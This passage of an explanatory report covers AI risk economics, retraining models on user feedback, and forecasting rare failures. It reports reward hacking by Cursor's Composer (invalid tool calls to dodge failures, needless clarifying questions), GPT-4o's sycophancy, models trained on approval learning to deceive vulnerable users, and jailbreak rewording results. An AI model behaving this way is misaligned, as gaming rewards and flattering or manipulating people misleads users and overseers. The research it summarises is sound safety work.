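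In Gan's scenario, AI companies pause for a year at the start of this period and continue their usual safety research. What they learn cuts all later hazards by 64 per cent. The pause adds little danger because the models in use are still fairly weak. The total risk falls to 40 per cent, but that figure is also an AI Futures Project judgement, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 per cent, the same calculation would give a risk of about 57 per cent after the pause. If research achieved nothing, the risk would be about 76 per cent, slightly worse than without a pause.

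Growing wealth would hardly help over 18 months, because an economy growing by 2 per cent a year gets only about 3 per cent richer in that time. Extra wealth may not lead to more safety anyway. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of AI services the same value however much people already have, which removes the reason for richer people to buy more safety. The argument for a hump is therefore stronger for the coming centuries than for a few years of very fast AI progress.

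### How much risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate gives humanity the best chance of survival. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could bring great wealth but also extinction.

A minimal version of this problem shows why the answer depends on γ, which economists also use to measure risk aversion. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and that the growth and the risk both end when society stops using it. Suppose also that people today value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10 per cent of consumption and an expected loss of 4 per cent, which is 1 per cent of four times a year's consumption.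 Society should continue using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

With γ = 1, the value of life rises slowly relative to consumption, and society would run AI for 60 years and accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it would stop after about eight years, having accepted a chance of about 8 per cent. With γ = 3, it would stop after about four years, having accepted a chance of about 4 per cent. People with a high γ soon gain little from extra consumption, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it. They might accept more danger if AI also cured fatal diseases, because it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

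A higher γ therefore supports stopping early in this problem, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model a γ above 1 makes survival possible while technology keeps growing. The results differ because, in the minimal version, society can reduce the danger only by stopping, and stopping makes it completely safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society can spend on safety while it grows, and existing technology stays dangerous after growth stops. Open-weight models fit that last assumption better, since developers cannot recall them.

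### Adopting AI before its harms are known

Jones treats the size of the risk as known. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that learns about the risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster.

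Suppose an industry would gain 1 unit by adopting AI this year instead of next, when everyone will know whether it is harmful. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is, in which case an industry that has already adopted it would suffer irreversible damage equal to four times next year's productivity. If productivity stays at 1, the expected damage is 0.8 and adopting now is worthwhile. If productivity grows by half, the expected damage is 1.2 and waiting is better, because growth has increased what the industry stands to lose but not what it gains by starting a year early.

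Companies will not choose the right pace of adoption if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough. Quartz reported that their preferred policy might combine a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

This conflicts less with Trammell and Aschenbrenner than it first appears to. One way their planner can increase safety is to ban the adoption of risky production processes, and the prospect of faster growth gives the planner a reason to be stricter. Both models therefore allow a society to develop technology quickly while limiting its use.

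Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the idea that society can learn about AI's harms by waiting to adopt it. If society learns about harms only by using AI, it learns nothing about them during a pause. Gans notes that economists usually worry that companies adopt new technology too slowly, whereas people who call for a pause think AI adoption is too fast.

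Suppose there are 20 industries like the one above, with productivity growing by half. If all of them wait, they will face the same 20 per cent chance of harm next year. If one adopts AI now, that industry has an expected loss of 0.2, but the other 19 learn whether AI is harmful. There is an 80 per cent chance that AI is safe, in which case they can adopt it next year and gain 1.5 each. Their combined expected gain is 22.8, more than 100 times the first industry's expected loss.

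Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is strongest for harms that researchers can study without wide use, for example by testing a model for dangerous knowledge before its release. Faults that appear only in real conditions are a reason for limited early use, as with robotaxis. But such a trial must be large enough to reveal the harm and small enough for society to recover from it, which is impossible if the first failure would be a global catastrophe.

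## Models retrained on their own users

Gans argues for limited early use because society can learn from it. Developers also learn from use, and they can improve a model directly by retraining it on its users' conversations, corrections and ratings. This is the most direct way wider use could make AI more capable. Meta has described this kind of retraining for its chatbot characters, the software company Cursor for its programming agent, and OpenAI for a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

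### Meta's chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users invent the characters and talk to them for fun or company. These conversations have no right or wrong answers, so Meta aimed to increase engagement, meaning how much people use the characters. Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, its own open-weight model, and made seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards.

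Meta can't train on engagement directly, because no formula connects a change in the model's weights to whether someone comes back tomorrow. It trains on a substitute, in a cycle that it repeats for each version:

1. Meta logs millions of conversations with the current model, removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, and picks a varied sample. No single character may supply more than 3 per cent of it.
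2. Trained annotators compare two possible replies to the same message and choose the more engaging one. They also mark replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase.
3. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score.
4. The chat model writes several replies to each of many recent user messages. Engineers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring replies, then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.

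The scores stand for probabilities. If replies A and B score r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

These predictions go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in only 57 per cent of the next month's batch, when guessing would score 50. After training on that batch as well, it matched 72 per cent. Training on recent messages also improves the chat model. Meta trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one on messages that users had sent to the latest version and the other on messages to earlier versions. Users of the first copy engaged 10.6 per cent more deeply. Because both copies started from the same model, this is the paper's best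 evidence that continuing use improves the product.

### What the new versions gained

Before adopting a version, Meta ran an A/B test, giving the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. Each test lasted seven days, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the characters. Engagement depth is the amount of use among people who used them at all. The table also gives the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

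| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate on users' messages | Win rate on internal testers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 (September 2024) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 (September 2024) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 (November 2024) | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
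| 14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 (March 2025) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. But their results show a slight fall in breadth for version 8, and only five versions clearly raised breadth after allowing for sampling error. If every change had lasted in full, the eight releases together would have raised breadth by about 21 per cent and depth by about 74 per cent. However, a seven-day test is too short to show whether users were responding to a lasting improvement or to novelty.

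Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, roughly all of that version's gain. Version 10 sent pictures without being asked, and this was the main reason people used it more.

The most impressive improvement in the paper came entirely before the public launch, when Meta relied mostly on internal testers. Between March and July 2024, scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B scores 87.5 per cent without any of this training, so the early versions had lost an ability that later ones nearly recovered. Violations of the instructions that define a character fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, but they had already fallen to 7.5 per cent a week before the launch.

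After seven months of learning from public use, Meta's model was more enjoyable to talk to but not more capable in general. Between versions 7 and 14, its score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50.5 to 58.7 per cent, while its score on a programming test fell from 66.6 to 55.8 per cent. Both scores remained below those of the original Llama model it was built from, which scored 68 and 86 per cent.

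### The release that failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any release on users' messages, but people used it less deeply than its predecessor. Nie and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies unlike any that annotators had compared. The reward model's scores for such replies were little better than guesses, and training favoured replies whose scores happened to be too high, which is a mild case of reward hacking.

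Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65 per cent, and ideally around 60. Under that rule, Meta would have rejected version 14, which had a win rate of 68 per cent and the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the win rates on users' messages and on internal testers' messages is a better warning sign. Version 12's win rate was 27 points lower on testers' messages, while version 14's was 11 points lower. Meta can calculate both rates before releasing a version.

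Habits can also spread without reward. In one experiment, engineers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using them could not raise the chat model's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the conversations as well as the reward.

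Automatic classifiers screen new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and send doubtful characters to human reviewers. Each new version must pass automatic tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. How well these safety measures work is hard to assess, because Nie and colleagues publish no rate of safety violations. They do report how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, which fell from 49 to 20 per cent between versions 9 and 15 in their results table, although their text gives lower figures. The model may have refused less because its judgement improved or because it became more permissive overall, and the refusal rate alone can't distinguish the two. The engagement figures also don't show whether people who talked to the characters more were better off for it.

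### A programming agent that changes several times a day

Cursor sells a code editor with its own AI agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a much faster retraining loop than Meta's. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from people using the current version. Software turns their reactions, such as whether they keep the agent's edits, into rewards. Engineers then adjust the model's weights, check the result on a set of programming tests and release it. The full cycle takes about five hours.

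Updating Composer quickly keeps the training data relevant, since nearly all of it comes from the version that Cursor is about to change. It also means that a company that tested the agent on Monday morning could be using a different version by the afternoon.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced these gains. The gains are modest but could still be worth having in a heavily used product, especially if they accumulate.

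Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reports a larger gain from using the same kind of data differently. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers kept after correcting or replacing its suggestions. A correction contains the right answer, whereas a reward indicates only that the model's attempt was poor. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The improvement carried over to programmers outside Tencent, and performance kept rising as Tencent added data.

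Acceptance is an imperfect measure of code quality, however. In the same process, another model cut the training examples down to pieces a programmer could check in seconds. People may accept short suggestions more readily even if the code is no better, so some of the ten points could come from the suggestions being shorter.

### Reward hacking in live use

Composer also learned to score well without completing its tasks. To read a file or run a command, it sends a request called a tool call, which must be correctly written. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

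Suppose, for illustration, that success earns one point, failure loses one point, and a hard task has a 20 per cent chance of success. A genuine attempt has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An invalid call removes the example from the data and scores zero, so it has the better expected score whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

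Composer also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start work. Engineers noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training a user with work to do will object. The team therefore treats each hack as a bug report. This is convincing for the cases they describe, because a programmer soon notices an agent that won't write code, but less so when the user enjoys the result.

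### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

OpenAI encountered that problem in April 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. An update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened.

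OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

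A small change in the weight given to users' approval can reverse a model's preferences. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update.

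The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could not have recalled an open-weight model this way.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its community forum). That focus also explains why the A/B test gave no warning. The test measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that people liked. A test with a thousand times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but been just as misleading. The incident differs from failures that are too rare to appear in a small trial,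 because sycophancy was common in the trial and registered as success on OpenAI's measures.

Meta found a similar bias in its own ratings. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to score flattery highly. Users also tend to skip the rating when the chatbot asks a useful question. Meta uses the model's predictions to help choose training examples, but no longer considers them suitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

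OpenAI also says it had overlooked that far more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so agreeable answers could do more damage. A growing product can become riskier in this way even if the model stays the same. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to consider trials with volunteers, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

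### Copying and selection

A single faulty update is fairly easy to reverse. Small shifts that built up over many generations would be worse, and two sets of experiments seem at first to give conflicting results on whether this happens.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, imitated what happens when people publish a chatbot's best answers and a developer trains the next model on them. They asked Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, to solve 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked each solution, and the researchers trained the next generation on the valid ones from that generation and earlier ones. If a puzzle had several valid solutions, they kept only the shortest.

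After five generations, the model solved 196 per cent more block puzzles, 196 per cent more puzzles about pushing boxes through a maze, and 401 per cent more puzzles about planning the work of Mars rovers. It also found longer solutions. The original model's plans for moving blocks mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The model was still far from mastering the puzzles. It solved 154 of the 1,000 block puzzles, up from 52.

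Most of the improvement came from filtering out invalid solutions. When Corrêa and colleagues kept them in the training data, the fifth generation solved only 79 block puzzles, even though it had 4,017 training examples instead of 356.

They also proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. Give each valid solution a reward of 1 and each invalid solution a reward of 0. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts the weights by an amount proportional to

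reward × (the change that would make this solution more likely).

Invalid solutions contribute nothing to the adjustment. Valid solutions become more likely, just as they do when the model is fine-tuned on them. The two methods change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step.

People can therefore reward a model without knowing it. If they post a chatbot's funniest rude replies more often than its helpful ones, and the next model trains on those posts, their choices act as a reward for rudeness. The developer never specified this reward and may not be able to work out what it was. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against safety training. In their experiment, though, a program stood in for users and kept only correct plans, so they did not test what real people's choices would reward.

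Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, reached a more reassuring result. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck, and then trained each generation on text written by the previous one. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later.

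Traits usually stayed the same or faded. When the models learned from documents written by their predecessors, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. When they learned from chat replies, amplification was hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated one run that had amplified sycophancy, changing only the random numbers used in the later generations, and saw the same rise in five of ten attempts. When they also retrained the first sycophantic model, they saw it in none. Models with strongly amplified traits often deteriorated in other ways, and one ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

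The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues always took the preferred reply from the newest model and the rejected reply from the original, as if users liked each version better than the last. When each generation continued from the previous one's weights, traits grew stronger over a wide range of settings, and many of the models remained fairly coherent. This amplification mostly disappeared when each generation started from the original model instead.

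These results are consistent with each other because copying and selection affect a model differently. Text from a sycophantic model contains about as much sycophancy as the model itself has, so training a new model to imitate that text should not make it more sycophantic. Selection shifts a model toward whatever is regularly chosen. In the planning experiment the program always chose valid plans, and in the DPO experiment the rule always chose the newer model's style. Users who regularly prefer flattery would likewise shift a model toward flattery.

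Starting afresh with each update protects against gradual build-up of traits, but not against a badly chosen reward. OpenAI describes its updates as starting from a pre-trained base model, yet a single update made ChatGPT sycophantic. Cursor appears to build each version on the last, which is closer to the setup where traits grew. Frequent checks matter more with this approach, because a shift too small to notice in five hours could become large over a few weeks. However, Roe and colleagues used small datasets and single exchanges, so the size of any such drift in a commercial product is uncertain.

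### Training for approval

Training models on user approval can produce worse behaviour than sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

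A developer would find this kind of targeting hard to spot. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Average ratings would not help, because the manipulated users give good ones. More users would make the problem worse only by raising the number of people affected, since 2 per cent of a billion is 20 million. But these users were simulated, with weaknesses the researchers had designed, and Williams and Carroll offer the results as a case study of the risk. Real vulnerability may be rarer, or harder for a model to recognise.

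Competition adds another source of pressure. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media influencers. Success and misconduct rose together:

| Setting | Gain | Change in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%; populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
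| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so even the largest increase may be small in absolute terms. If one post in 100 contained disinformation before the training, about three in 100 would contain it afterwards. Still, the gain in engagement is similar in size to Meta's best gain in breadth, and anyone who measured only engagement would have considered it a success.

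Because of this trade-off, companies that show restraint could also lose business. A seller with honest advertisements loses customers to dishonest rivals as long as customers can't tell the difference. AI developers that avoid flattery might likewise lose users who prefer a flattering chatbot. But El and Zou trained models to please a simulated audience, and real customers can complain, leave bad reviews or sue. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, even though its market is highly competitive.

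### Data from users or money from users

None of these loops shows that user data drives much of the progress in frontier models. Meta's loop made a chatbot more engaging but no better than Llama at mathematics or programming. Cursor's and Tencent's loops improved programming tools that were already in use. Jackson and colleagues write that coding models are still trained mainly in simulated environments, where an agent works on invented tasks and a computer checks the results. They value live use mostly because people are harder to simulate than computers.

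The planning experiment produced the largest improvement in ability of any case here, and it needed no users because a program could check the plans. Where a developer can check answers automatically, as in much of mathematics and programming, it can generate as many tasks as it has the computing power to run. Users' judgements matter most for qualities that only people can assess, such as tone or whether an answer was what they wanted. Retraining a model on its users is therefore likely to affect how it treats people more than how capable it is.

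Customers also pay for computing power, which now appears to be their larger contribution. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows how quickly this contribution has grown. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and some are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
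| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving customers, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about $23 million in customer revenue left after those costs, a tiny fraction of what it spent on computing for research. In the first half of 2026, it had almost $11 billion left, nearly twice what it spent on research computing. Other expenses still led to an operating loss of $693 million for that half-year, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit between April and June.

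Investors paid for the earlier growth and could pay for much more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Investors presumably provided that money because they expected many paying customers, so usage mattered even before the revenue from it covered Anthropic's costs. Usage will have to keep growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

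Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply, so in the short run an extra customer may leave less computing for research. In practice, customers have not crowded out research. Their share of computing fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent over the year, while revenue grew fourteenfold.

Revenue from customers can influence how a developer trains its models, as ratings do, though more slowly. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and do office work, and Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it. A developer with such customers has good reason to make its models better at programming, which is also the skill it needs to automate its own research. Mowshowitz describes that automation as Anthropic's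 core business plan. If the plan succeeds, the company's own researchers may become the users whose work with the model most improves the next one.

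## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

GPT-4o's sycophancy was common enough for people to notice within days, but a much rarer failure may never show up before release. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a 10,000-query test. At a billion queries a day, the same behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

A test without failures only puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate. If a failure has probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing none in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. By this "rule of three", *n* tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering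 the limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million answers without a failure, even if the test queries were just like real ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a method for using small tests to forecast failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times larger.

### Counting near misses

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a new answer to it will show a particular behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. Suppose a model refuses one dangerous request every time and another 999 times in 1,000. A test that asked each once would probably record two refusals, even though the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of not refusing the second.

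Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found many such near misses. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable word at each step, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

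Some of these failures may be false alarms, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of questions as failures after 10,000 answers to each question. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

### Extending the tail

Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst will be in four steps:

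1. They draw a sample of test queries, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. They convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
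4. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they convert back into a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Under the formula, −log *p* shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third at each step. The first two rows come from a test, and the others are forecasts.

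| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^(−6) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−4) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 10^(−2.7) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 10^(−1.8) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 10^(−1.2) |

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has

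S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β),

and μ and β set its position and spread. At high scores ε is tiny, so S(ψ) is almost equal to ε and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores behave this way by analogy with the regular improvement of models during training, and they check the forecasts against data, but they do not prove it. The formula also implies that some query will eventually elicit the behaviour almost every time. That can't be right for something the model can't do, such as explain a process it knows nothing about, so the method should overestimate the danger there.

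### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating answers.

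In a second set of experiments, with no attacker, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives a chatbot before customers use it. They tested whether any of these prompts led Claude to answer multiple-choice questions by choosing misaligned actions, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows the average errors converted into factors, where a factor of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

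| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one occurrence | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

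A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the average error, a factor of 47. Seventy-two per cent of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The direction of the errors also matters, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability of dangerous instructions 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

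The third row covers risk spread across many queries. Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk could be high even when the probability for each query was low.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step, however the model phrased it. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When the highest probability was below 50 per cent in the test but above it in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four, so a developer relying on it alone would have had no warning in the remaining quarter of cases.

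These results suggest that wider use need not make a model's behaviour unpredictable. More queries produced failures that the tests had not shown, but the risk grew fairly regularly. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but they tested extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

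### The cost of measuring rare events

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed by making an unsafe version of the model, adding to its internal calculations a vector that steers it away from refusing. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average weight across all the sampled answers estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

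This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per question, which is too few to confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

To understand and fix a failure, engineers also need realistic examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing methods can produce such examples with little compute. The researchers generated a billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and searched them for simple behaviours such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They found real examples of behaviours with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000, and compared these with the examples each method produced.

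No method was faithful and also needed little compute. Writing special prompts or steering the model improved little after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up after about a million runs, but finding those examples requires the sampling that engineers want to avoid. Importance sampling can therefore give estimates that are too low, because if the steered model almost never produces one kind of failure, the sample will probably contain no examples of it to weight.

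### Users who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same mix as those in the test, and their simulated attackers never change approach after a refusal, though real attackers do. Even small changes in wording can make a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability that the model Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for the worst of 25 rewordings.

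Attackers can also share what works. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a wording that succeeds half the time. A million queries would then produce about five successes. If someone posted the wording online and 1 per cent of the next million queries copied it, those queries would produce about 5,000. A forecast that was accurate for the first million queries could therefore be too low by a factor of 1,000 for the second million.

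Developers can test directly how a model handles persistent attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes tests in which automated attackers adjust their strategy over several messages. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts. The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to redirect an agent. An earlier model resisted 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81 per cent chance of withstanding 100 in a row, compared with 2 per cent for the earlier model. Astra's chance of withstanding 1,000 in a row would be 12 per cent.

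### Replaying last month's conversations

The mix of ordinary queries also changes as people find new uses for a product. OpenAI has studied how much this matters in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers took conversations from the previous version of ChatGPT, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They then had a third model look for misbehaviour in the new replies, and used the rate it found to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

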